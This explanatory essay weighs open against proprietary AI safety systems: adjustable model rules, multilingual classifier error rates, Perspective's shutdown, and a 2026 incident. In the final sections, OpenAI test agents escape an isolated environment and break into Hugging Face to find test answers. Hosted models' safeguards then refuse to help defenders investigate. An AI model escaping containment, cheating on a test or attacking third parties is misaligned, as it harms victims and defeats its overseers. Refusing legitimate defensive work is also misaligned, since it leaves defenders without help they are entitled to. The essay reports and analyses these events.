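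Aroyo and colleagues suggest keeping the full spread of ratings for each demographic group, so that a developer can at least see that group C objects to the joke. Separate rules would help if the groups used separate sites. But when all three share one forum, somebody has to decide whether the joke stays, even if the filter's code is open. People within a community also disagree about harm, though advocates of community control often write as if each community had a single view.

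### Closed does not mean uniform

Defenders of proprietary systems can accept all of this and still reject Pistilli and Kaffee's conclusion, because a company can keep its technology private while letting customers adjust how it behaves. One hosted classifier could serve both websites in the example by returning a probability for each post and letting each site set its own threshold for acting, 0.8 for the forum and 0.1 for the game. OpenAI's hosted moderation service already returns scores that customers can use in roughly this way.

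Chatbots can vary too. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* describes a model trained to behave in three ways: lawful and constructive, unfiltered, or quick to refuse. A system-level instruction switches between them, so a central developer doesn't technically have to give everyone the same safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, the day Pistilli's post appeared. NYU Stern reports that they let parents limit what ChatGPT told their teenagers about body image, sexuality, dieting and risky activities.

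The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should act, sets out the company's broader system for adjusting their behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule and instruction has a level of authority. Hard rules are at the top, and neither developers nor users can override them. Defaults are below them and apply until someone asks for something different. Users have to change some defaults explicitly, including those on truthfulness and objectivity, but the model can infer from the conversation that they want a different tone. If someone asks ChatGPT to insult them for fun, it should usually do so despite a default rule against abuse.

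OpenAI also accepts much of the premise about values. In the same post, it says that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context, and argues that greater intelligence alone would not enable a model to determine which ethical trade-offs to make. Unlike Pistilli and Kaffee, OpenAI concludes that it should publish a few firm limits and make most other rules adjustable.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that centres the document on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work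 within the remaining limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

The new text explicitly addresses Pistilli's complaint. A passage Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but it should not treat its guess about their later feelings as a decision they have already made. This is close to the behaviour Pistilli wanted from the companion, and it comes from a company whose best models are closed. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

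Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and conduct it wants from the model. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for rules of action. Under the January 2026 version, businesses that build on Claude can adjust many of its default behaviours, and users can adjust some within the limits those businesses set. A short list of hard constraints applies to everyone.

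In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and Anthropic later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. But the method favoured statements that had support across different groups of opinion, and statements that divided people tended to drop out, so it was better at finding common ground than at resolving disagreements. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may reach different conclusions when they deliberate together than when researchers ask them one at a time.

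### What customers still cannot change

Customers cannot change OpenAI's hard rules, which mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the chain of command. Further safeguards apply to users under 18. The company says it imposes hard rules only where it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models.

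Most people would accept these aims, but they might still disagree about how to apply them. Suppose a charity wants a chatbot to give precise advice on safer doses to people who use illegal drugs. The charity might think refusing causes physical harm, whereas OpenAI might think answering does. Laws also differ between countries, so a rule against breaking the law can have different effects in different places. In such cases, the charity can argue for an exception or choose another supplier, but it can't rewrite the rule.

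Customers may not be able to see exactly where a limit lies. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that one section of an earlier version of the Model Spec was intended to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. But in March 2026 the company wrote that the document does not include every internal policy distinction. OpenAI also admitted again in October that its models fail to follow the published text in some respects.

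OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes to its rulebook since the first version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company invited people to say where they disagree with the latest version. Anyone may also copy and reuse the text. But OpenAI's own staff approve the final changes, and editing a copy has no effect on ChatGPT. The company can also change which rules users may override. In October it moved its rule on controlling and communicating an action's side effects from the top level, where users could not override it, to the user level. On paper that gave users more freedom, but a later revision could take some away.

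Whoever runs the product also controls most of the available settings. A school can make a chatbot stricter than its pupils would like, and a parent can do the same to a teenager. This customisation moves decisions from the AI company to its customers, who may not consult the people affected. The same is true of an open filter, since whoever runs the website would choose its settings.

So a good hosted service would be enough for the forum and the game. Disagreement about values is an argument against proprietary safety only where it concerns rules that customers can't change, or where people object to a private company having the final say at all.

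### Rules that should not vary

Some rules should be the same everywhere, most clearly the one against child sexual abuse material. The threshold formula lets each site estimate the harm from its own mistakes, which is reasonable for the bereavement forum because most of that harm falls on its own members. But a site that tolerates abuse images might put the harm from a false negative at zero, when it falls on the children in the images, who never agreed to the site's rules and have no vote on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both bar customers from permitting sexual content involving children.

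The same reasoning covers help with weapons capable of mass killing, since the victims could be anywhere. It does not cover everything a majority finds offensive. There is a good case for making a rule universal if breaking it seriously injures people outside the community that wants the exception, and a much weaker one if the members mainly bear the risk themselves and can leave. Many cases fall in between. For instance, everyone on a forum that encourages dangerous dieting may be there willingly, but some members may be 14-year-olds.

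Even a universal rule leaves borderline cases to decide. A filter for child abuse must not block survivors who describe what happened to them, or teenagers who ask a health service about sex. Communities can reasonably help decide those cases without being able to relax the ban. A universal rule also does not have to be secret or belong to a company. Legislatures have banned child abuse images in public laws, which people can read and challenge in court.

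## How well do centrally built safety classifiers cover other languages and settings?

A rule against threats protects people only if the filter enforcing it can detect threats in their language. Communities may disagree about what counts as harm, but researchers can measure how well a classifier applies a given definition by counting its false positives and false negatives on labelled texts. Advocates of openness expect classifiers built by a few companies to do worse in languages and settings that the designers know less well. The evidence supports this, but it also shows that open classifiers fail in the same languages and settings, sometimes more often than proprietary ones.

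### How a classifier learns

To build a simple safety classifier, people or AI models first label example texts as safe or unsafe. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Training then finds the combination of those numbers that best separates the unsafe examples from the safe ones. The classifier scores a new text by how much it resembles each group, so it can easily misjudge kinds of text that were rare in its examples.

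GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a filter for Singlish, an English creole that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of "ceca", the abbreviation for a trade agreement with India, which some Singaporeans use as a slur for Indian nationals. A classifier trained without examples of the slur has no basis for connecting it with racism. The agency collected 8.9 million comments from local forums and kept 138,000, half of them from threads likely to contain abuse. Even so, only 8,375 counted as unsafe, and 82 of those fell under self-harm.

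Adding training examples doesn't help if a classifier learns the wrong pattern from them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the word "gay" as evidence of hate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open multilingual classifier, describes a similar shortcut, in which a non-Latin script alone raises a text's danger score.

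Labels can be biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research which found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Labellers called fewer of the tweets offensive when researchers told them which dialect they were probably reading. Developers have more data for English than for any other language, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

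### Five closed services on English text

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They couldn't inspect the services' internals, so they sent about five million queries and studied the answers. The texts came from four English datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. Civil Comments contains long comments with explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and other implicit hate.

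| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service wrongly flagged at least half of the harmless texts in both datasets. OpenAI's missed a quarter of the explicit abuse and more than half of the implicit abuse. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, did well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw published that dataset, and Perspective did much worse on SBIC.

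To find out why the services failed, Hartmann and colleagues swapped or masked individual words and recorded how the scores changed. Words such as "gay" and "Jews" made the services more likely to label harmless sentences as hate, while cheerful words such as "lucky" made them more likely to miss hateful ones. The services also flagged people arguing against hate and members of minorities reclaiming a slur.

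Some of these errors come from the thresholds for flagging text. The services were often better at ranking texts by danger than at deciding which to flag, which suggests that different thresholds would help. Only Perspective gave customers much advice on choosing one. Other apparent errors may be labeling mistakes in the datasets. Two of the researchers reread a sample of texts that the datasets labeled harmless but OpenAI's service flagged. They judged about a tenth hateful and were unsure about a slightly larger share.

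Testing on equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts also makes a filter look more useful than it would be on an ordinary website. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts are hateful and the site uses Amazon's service, the most accurate on Civil Comments. At the error rates in the table, the service would catch 92 of the hateful posts but also flag about 740 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged posts would be harmless. *HateDay* (2024) avoids this distortion by drawing random samples of tweets from a single day, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries.

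Closed services share these failings with other models. Researchers had already found that models anyone could download relied on identity words in the same way, and Hartmann and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had fixed the problem. In an older test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, two research models and two commercial services all flagged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, and the commercial services did worst.

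### What local data changed in Singapore

In 2024, GovTech compared open and closed systems on the same Singaporean texts, scoring them from 0 to 1 on how well they found unsafe texts without flagging safe ones. LionGuard, which GovTech released openly, scored 0.819 on Singlish, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.588 for Perspective and 0.459 for Meta's open Llama Guard. However, the same three closed language models had labelled both LionGuard's training examples and the test texts, which probably raised LionGuard's score.

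Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, repeated the comparison with a new version and more competitors. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows scores multiplied by 100. GovTech helped build RabakBench, a public test made from Singlish texts and their translations into Tamil and other languages.

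| System | Availability | GovTech's own test | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | Open classifier, closed embeddings | 77.0 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Closed | 54.7 | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Closed | 57.1 | 69.6 | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Closed | 53.8 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Closed | 36.8 | 62.5 | 73.4 |
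| Llama Guard 3 8B | Open | 27.1 | 55.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Open | 26.5 | 60.6 | 73.0 |

Being open gave the general-purpose classifiers no advantage here. Both versions of Llama Guard had the lowest scores on GovTech's test and on RabakBench's Singlish texts. In Tamil, Google's closed service and the open Llama Guard 4 scored almost the same, and both beat the local classifier. OpenAI's score of 7.4 means it missed nearly all the unsafe Tamil texts.

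RabakBench probably overstates how well LionGuard 2 works. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lost in Localization* that they produced about 22% of the original texts by searching for sentences that fooled five existing filters, which included Llama Guard 3 and filters from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, but not LionGuard 2. About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 87, almost as high as LionGuard 2 on Singlish. The general filters' low scores therefore show that they missed a lot of local abuse, but LionGuard 2's high score is little evidence of how well it leaves harmless posts alone.

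Tan and colleagues provide better evidence for local data by keeping the classifier's design the same and changing only the training examples. The classifier averaged 45.3 when trained on public English datasets and 80.3 when trained on Singaporean comments. Combining the two added only about one point. Machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples made the results worse, apparently because the translations lost the abusive meaning or got the context wrong.

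Open weights helped GovTech adapt a general classifier. In a pilot, the team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Singlish, which raised its score on RabakBench's Singlish texts from 55.2 to 89.8. But fine-tuning took 16 hours on a specialised chip, while LionGuard 2's design reached 85.8 after a minute of training on an ordinary processor.

That cheaper design relies on a closed OpenAI embedding model. When the team substituted open embedding models, the best of them scored 61.4 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, compared with 88.1 for OpenAI's, though one open model beat OpenAI's on GovTech's own test. GovTech published LionGuard 2's weights, but anyone who runs it as designed still has to send each text to OpenAI.

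### Beyond English and Singlish

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers wrote some of the texts and corrected machine translations of others. On average, the models scored five to six points lower in the regional languages than in English, and did worst in Tamil and Burmese.

Closed and open models again overlapped in how much their scores dropped outside English. When judging ordinary requests, OpenAI's closed GPT-4o fell from 94.9 in English to 92.3 in the regional languages. Among the open models, Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6, while gpt-oss 20B barely changed, from 87.9 to 87.1.

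The models had more trouble with local customs than with language. The researchers listed things people should not do in each country and wrote requests for content that encouraged them. Even in English, GPT-4o scored only 65.2 on these requests and Llama Guard 4 scored 46.0. Culture may not account for the entire drop, because the proportion of harmful requests differed between the two sets, which affects the scores. Some items had no agreed answer because local reviewers disagreed about matters such as criticism of Thailand's royal family.

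Sabadin and colleagues examined both kinds of error more closely. They ran five open systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. Each system had to distinguish hateful statements without slurs or swearing from harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it. The table shows results for the two largest models in four of the languages. Both models belong to or build on the open Qwen family.

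| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless texts flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless texts flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, but only because they flagged less Hindi text overall, including hate. False positives alone therefore make the models look better for Hindi speakers than they were. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless texts than in any other language and missed far more hate than in English.

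A different threshold would not solve this. Given one hateful and one harmless text picked at random, PolyGuard scores the hateful one higher 87% of the time in English, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. Guessing would give 50%. Individual native speakers reached 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi on the same measure, so people could tell the texts apart. A bereavement forum and a children's game can share a classifier and set their own thresholds only if its scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

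Making Qwen3Guard larger widened the gap between languages. Its average score for ranking texts in nine languages rose from 65% with 0.6 billion parameters to 81% with 8 billion, but its score rose only four points in Arabic and didn't improve in Hindi.

The test is limited because its texts follow templates, and because Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built to judge requests to chatbots rather than hate speech. All three researchers also have ties to a company that sells moderation technology, and they argue for the kind of approach it uses. But they published their code and the result for every text, so others can check the figures.

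In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026), Mozilla.ai, part of the Mozilla group, tested three classifiers on chatbot answers about asylum, where a generic filter may not recognise the danger. For example, advising someone to contact their embassy is usually harmless, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest. The team wrote 30 questions in English and translated them into Farsi. Three chatbots answered them, and the classifiers judged the answers against the same written policy in each language.

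Changing the language of the policy often changed the result, though it should have made no difference. Glider, an open model, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. OpenAI's closed GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, reversed its verdict on 10% to 21%. FlowJudge, also open, changed its score by two points or more on at most 3%, but it scored nearly everything highly, so its consistency may only reflect leniency. The sample is small, and the human scores used for comparison came from one person.

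### When everyone has the same blind spot

Pistilli and Kaffee warn that closed systems spread the blind spots of a few rule-makers to everyone. Error rates for individual classifiers can't alone show whether this happens, because they don't measure whether different services make mistakes about the same people.

Suppose ten services each wrongly block 5% of their users. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten block a particular person is 0.05 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in ten trillion. If they all use one classifier with the same settings, the chance is 5%. For a million people who use all ten services, the results would be:

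| | Ten independent classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People blocked by at least one service | About 401,000 | 50,000 |
| People blocked by all ten | Almost certainly none | 50,000 |

People average half a block each in both cases. Sharing a classifier spares about 351,000 people from being blocked at all, but it blocks 50,000 from all ten services. That is a bad trade if losing access to every service is much worse than having to switch to another. A shared classifier also lets the same threats through on all ten services.

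*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) raises the same concern about hiring and lending. It shows that decisions can get worse overall when several firms adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. This finding may not apply to content filters, because employers compete for the same applicants while any number of websites can carry the same post. But the paper also discusses the fear that a shared algorithm could lock an applicant out of a whole market, which is closer to the position of the 50,000.

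Different products can make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that when decision-makers shared training data, the same people were reliably more likely to get bad results from all of them. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how they adapted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. If all ten services misread a dialect that 1% of people speak, those people may be blocked by all of them, even if the services differ in other ways.

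Hartmann and colleagues found that five separate closed services shared a weakness, relying too heavily on identity words. The open models Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard also shared one, performing close to chance in Arabic and Hindi. Blind spots can therefore spread without secrecy. If everyone runs the same open classifier unchanged, it blocks the same people everywhere, just as a hosted one would. Users can retrain an open classifier, as GovTech did with Llama Guard, but a single correction to a hosted classifier reaches every customer at once.

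*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared algorithms make systemic exclusion more likely. It also argues that a single algorithm can both reduce and increase people's control over their own prospects, by making it harder to work for a better result but easier to game the system. The ten-services example compares two extremes, and nobody has measured how many people real moderation systems block from every service.

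### Data, money or secrecy?

Most of these failures come from poor or missing data. GovTech's experiment is the clearest evidence, because local examples nearly doubled the score of an otherwise identical classifier. Adding a language to the training set may not be enough. PolyGuard's training set included Arabic and Hindi but relied heavily on machine translations of English safety data.

Good data is scarce partly because companies spend less on some languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses figures that EU law requires platforms to publish. On X, Portuguese had 9% as many human moderators per post as English, and Arabic and Spanish had 7%, according to The Media Leader. All three languages have many speakers, so speaker numbers alone can't explain the neglect. YouTube gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators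 than it gave English, so a company can choose differently. These figures describe staff rather than classifiers, but companies need people who know a language to check a classifier's mistakes.

*Inequalities and Content Moderation* attributes similar neglect in Africa to platforms seeing some markets as unprofitable. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that missing data is only part of the problem, because developers design models and text-processing methods around English and colonial governments suppressed many of the languages that now lack resources. If so, collecting more examples will help less in languages whose words and grammar the underlying models handle badly.

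Open classifiers make the same errors, so secrecy can't be the main cause, but it makes the errors harder to find and correct. Hartmann and colleagues had to pay for some of their queries, and one part of the audit took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft's service. François and colleagues note that some closed services don't return the probability scores needed to calculate certain standard measures. Sabadin and colleagues, by contrast, could run every open system themselves on a workstation and one rented graphics processor.

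Opening a classifier lets local teams fix it, but somebody still has to pay for the work and supply the examples. GovTech had public money, access to open models and native speakers to test the results. Even so, LionGuard 2 does worst in Tamil, because every embedding model the team tried handled Tamil badly and the team lacked good Tamil examples.

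## What happens to people who depend on a safety system they cannot change?

Even when customers can adjust a hosted classifier, its owner can alter it, shut it down or refuse to serve them. Two events in 2026 help show how much harm this dependence does. Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective, its free comment-scoring service, and hosted AI models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

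### The end of Perspective

Perspective has been running since 2017. A website or researcher sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for related qualities such as threats and insults. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. (David Hartmann also led the earlier audit of five commercial moderation services.)

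Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped taking new users in February and will not help existing ones move to another service, though it notes that Perspective inspired various other tools.

Websites have had at least ten months to find a replacement, but they can't simply carry their old settings over to it. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores using a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and on most sites the share is far lower. Suppose a score s is an accurate probability for that even mix, and let r be the share of comments on a particular site that are toxic. The probability that a comment on the site is toxic is then:

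p = (s × r) / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

If 1% of a site's comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 has only about a 4% chance of being toxic. The bereavement forum that wanted to remove only posts that were more than 80% likely to be toxic would have to set its threshold at about 0.997. In practice, sites find these thresholds by trial and error, and they have to start again whenever they adopt a new classifier or the owner retrains the old one.

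Researchers stand to lose more. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and sorted them by what the researchers did with it.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing it as a detector of toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Judging the output of language models, or prompts meant to provoke them | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering the text used to train language models | 29 |
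| Criticising the tool or its use | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as their measuring instrument, so their findings depend on what it measured and whether it changed. *Computational Reproducibility in Computational Social Science* (2023) had already listed Perspective among the services that researchers cannot control or inspect, and warned that studies could become obsolete along with such products.

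### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions or publishing a full list of changes. It announced updates in an online group but said it could not cover every one there.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) measured how changes to Perspective, a toxicity-scoring API, affected results on RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers use this collection of text openings to test whether a language model will continue them with abuse. Rescoring the collection with a later version of Perspective moved around 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known comparison.

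Suppose two language models produce equally toxic text, and a laboratory tests one before an update to Perspective and the other after it. Perspective flags 300 of the first model's 1,000 replies. The update cuts the count by 49%, so Perspective flags 153 of the second model's 1,000 replies. The second model appears about half as toxic, although only the measuring tool has changed.

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, because people invent new slurs and coded insults. A website benefits from the latest version, but a researcher comparing results across years needs the old one. Open weights serve both because anyone can keep a copy of each version. A closed provider could also serve both by keeping numbered versions available, so secrecy isn't the only problem, but its customers can't make it do that. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation service also lets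 customers request the latest model by a name that stays the same when the model changes.

### One company's definition of toxicity

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The people who labelled Perspective's training examples followed a looser rule, under which either rudeness or the likely effect was enough, so Perspective was trained on a different definition from the one its users had read.

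The published definition also has problems. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Toxic comments may drive some readers away while keeping others arguing, so a comment's text alone doesn't determine its effect.

Researchers then applied the score to things it was not designed to measure, such as hate speech and political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgments of incivility never rose above 0.33 at any threshold they chose. A filter would get that score if a third of its flags were correct and it found a third of the uncivil tweets. Jigsaw is not solely to blame, because researchers chose to use the tool and often didn't mention that it was designed to measure something else.

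Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and researchers also used it to grade finished models. Using the same tool for both created a more serious problem. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags harmless posts in African American English. If a developer filters out those posts, the training data will contain less of the dialect, and the model will probably write less of it. The model then gets a good score from Perspective, partly because of the filtering mistake. Grading the model with an independent tool might reveal the mistake.

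Outsiders could find such errors but not explain them. In one test, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who labelled its examples or how the labellers worked, so outsiders could not tell whether the gap came from the labellers, their instructions or the choice of texts.

### What an open release would have preserved

If Jigsaw had published each version of the model, researchers could repeat old measurements after December and run the same version on new text. If it had also published the labelling instructions and details of the labellers, they could look for the causes of the model's biases. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language and the labelling guidelines, and either to help pay for a successor or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. A precedent for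 such a handover is Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

In the meantime, they have saved what they can by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A researcher can use the archive to check a new classifier against these scores, but not to learn how Perspective would have scored a different text. To protect privacy and respect the datasets' licences, the archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, some of which may no longer be accessible.

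An open release would not have kept the service running. Somebody would have to pay for the servers and retrain the model as language changed, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost. They note that research grants usually end long before such a tool stops needing maintenance.

It also would not have fixed the definition of toxicity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published for three competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its makers warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Open models that read a written policy let users choose their own definition, but Hartmann and colleagues found that people track changes to those policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to its models.

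Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw was more open than its competitors, publishing training data, descriptions of the model and its own tests for bias. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They make a strong case that researchers should not depend on a measuring tool they cannot preserve. But for a website that only wants to hide abusive comments, Perspective's closure is more like an ordinary change of supplier.

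### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype it never planned to release, could turn software flaws into working attacks. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. They got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

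| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in OpenAI's test reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network, traces it and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models did it |

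Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company's staff then had to work out what the agents had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack material. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

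The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, which let the staff reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and stolen credentials within the company's systems.

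Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini notes that Delangue's business is built around open-source AI.

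### What people made of it

Andrew Ng, whose AI Fund backs start-ups that can build on free models, treated the episode as a clear example of openness improving safety. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he wrote that a closed model had launched the attack, safeguards had kept other closed models from defending against it, and an open model had then helped. He accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed instructions on harming people. But he compared AI to a hammer, whose effects depend more on who uses it than on its design.

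Ng gets the order of events right, but he was writing while details were still emerging. Hugging Face initially assumed that the attacker was using either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open model without restrictions, but neither was true. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its products. Safeguards of the same kind stopped Hugging Face from investigating the resulting attack.

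Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, focused on that imbalance in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). He called it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models against an attack by OpenAI's models, though he was only guessing that OpenAI's were among those that had refused. He also said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the incident. He thinks there is "a risk" that restrictions meant to make people safer are doing the opposite. That claim is easier to defend than Ng's conclusion, because it needs only evidence that safeguards sometimes block defenders. Willison also notes that people can probably remove any restrictions in open models by fine-tuning, and both attackers and defenders can do that.

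Some readers dismissed the affair as marketing for OpenAI's models. Willison found 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion, and replied that the theory would require Hugging Face, the victim, to be part of the deception.

The way OpenAI ran the test gives better grounds for scepticism. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the dangerous activity. It also found that giving its models the instructions and software setup they have in its coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the baseline. If these results are right, the attack is evidence that OpenAI failed to contain an experiment, but not that a customer could have done the same with a hosted model or that hosted safeguards are useless against attackers. However, OpenAI ran these checks itself after the attack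 and describes some of them as preliminary.

The same report also gives some support to the case for outside scrutiny. Agents in the test took over an internal server on 26 June. The next day OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to the test, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Outsiders could not see those signals, and Hugging Face had to wait for OpenAI to tell it who had attacked. Publishing a model's weights would not have solved this, since the main attacker was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently.

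The defenders' experience is an argument for open weights, but only a weak one for publishing safety tools. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it controlled. Seeing the hosted providers' filters, or the policies behind them, would not have solved its problem, because the providers would still have been running them. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model, which many smaller victims would not. It did not say how much time it lost to the refusals or how accurate GLM-5.2's reconstruction was.

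### Why a filter turns defenders away

Blocking a defender is sometimes a deliberate choice. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more attackers and makes the classifiers harder to trick, but it also blocks more legitimate users.

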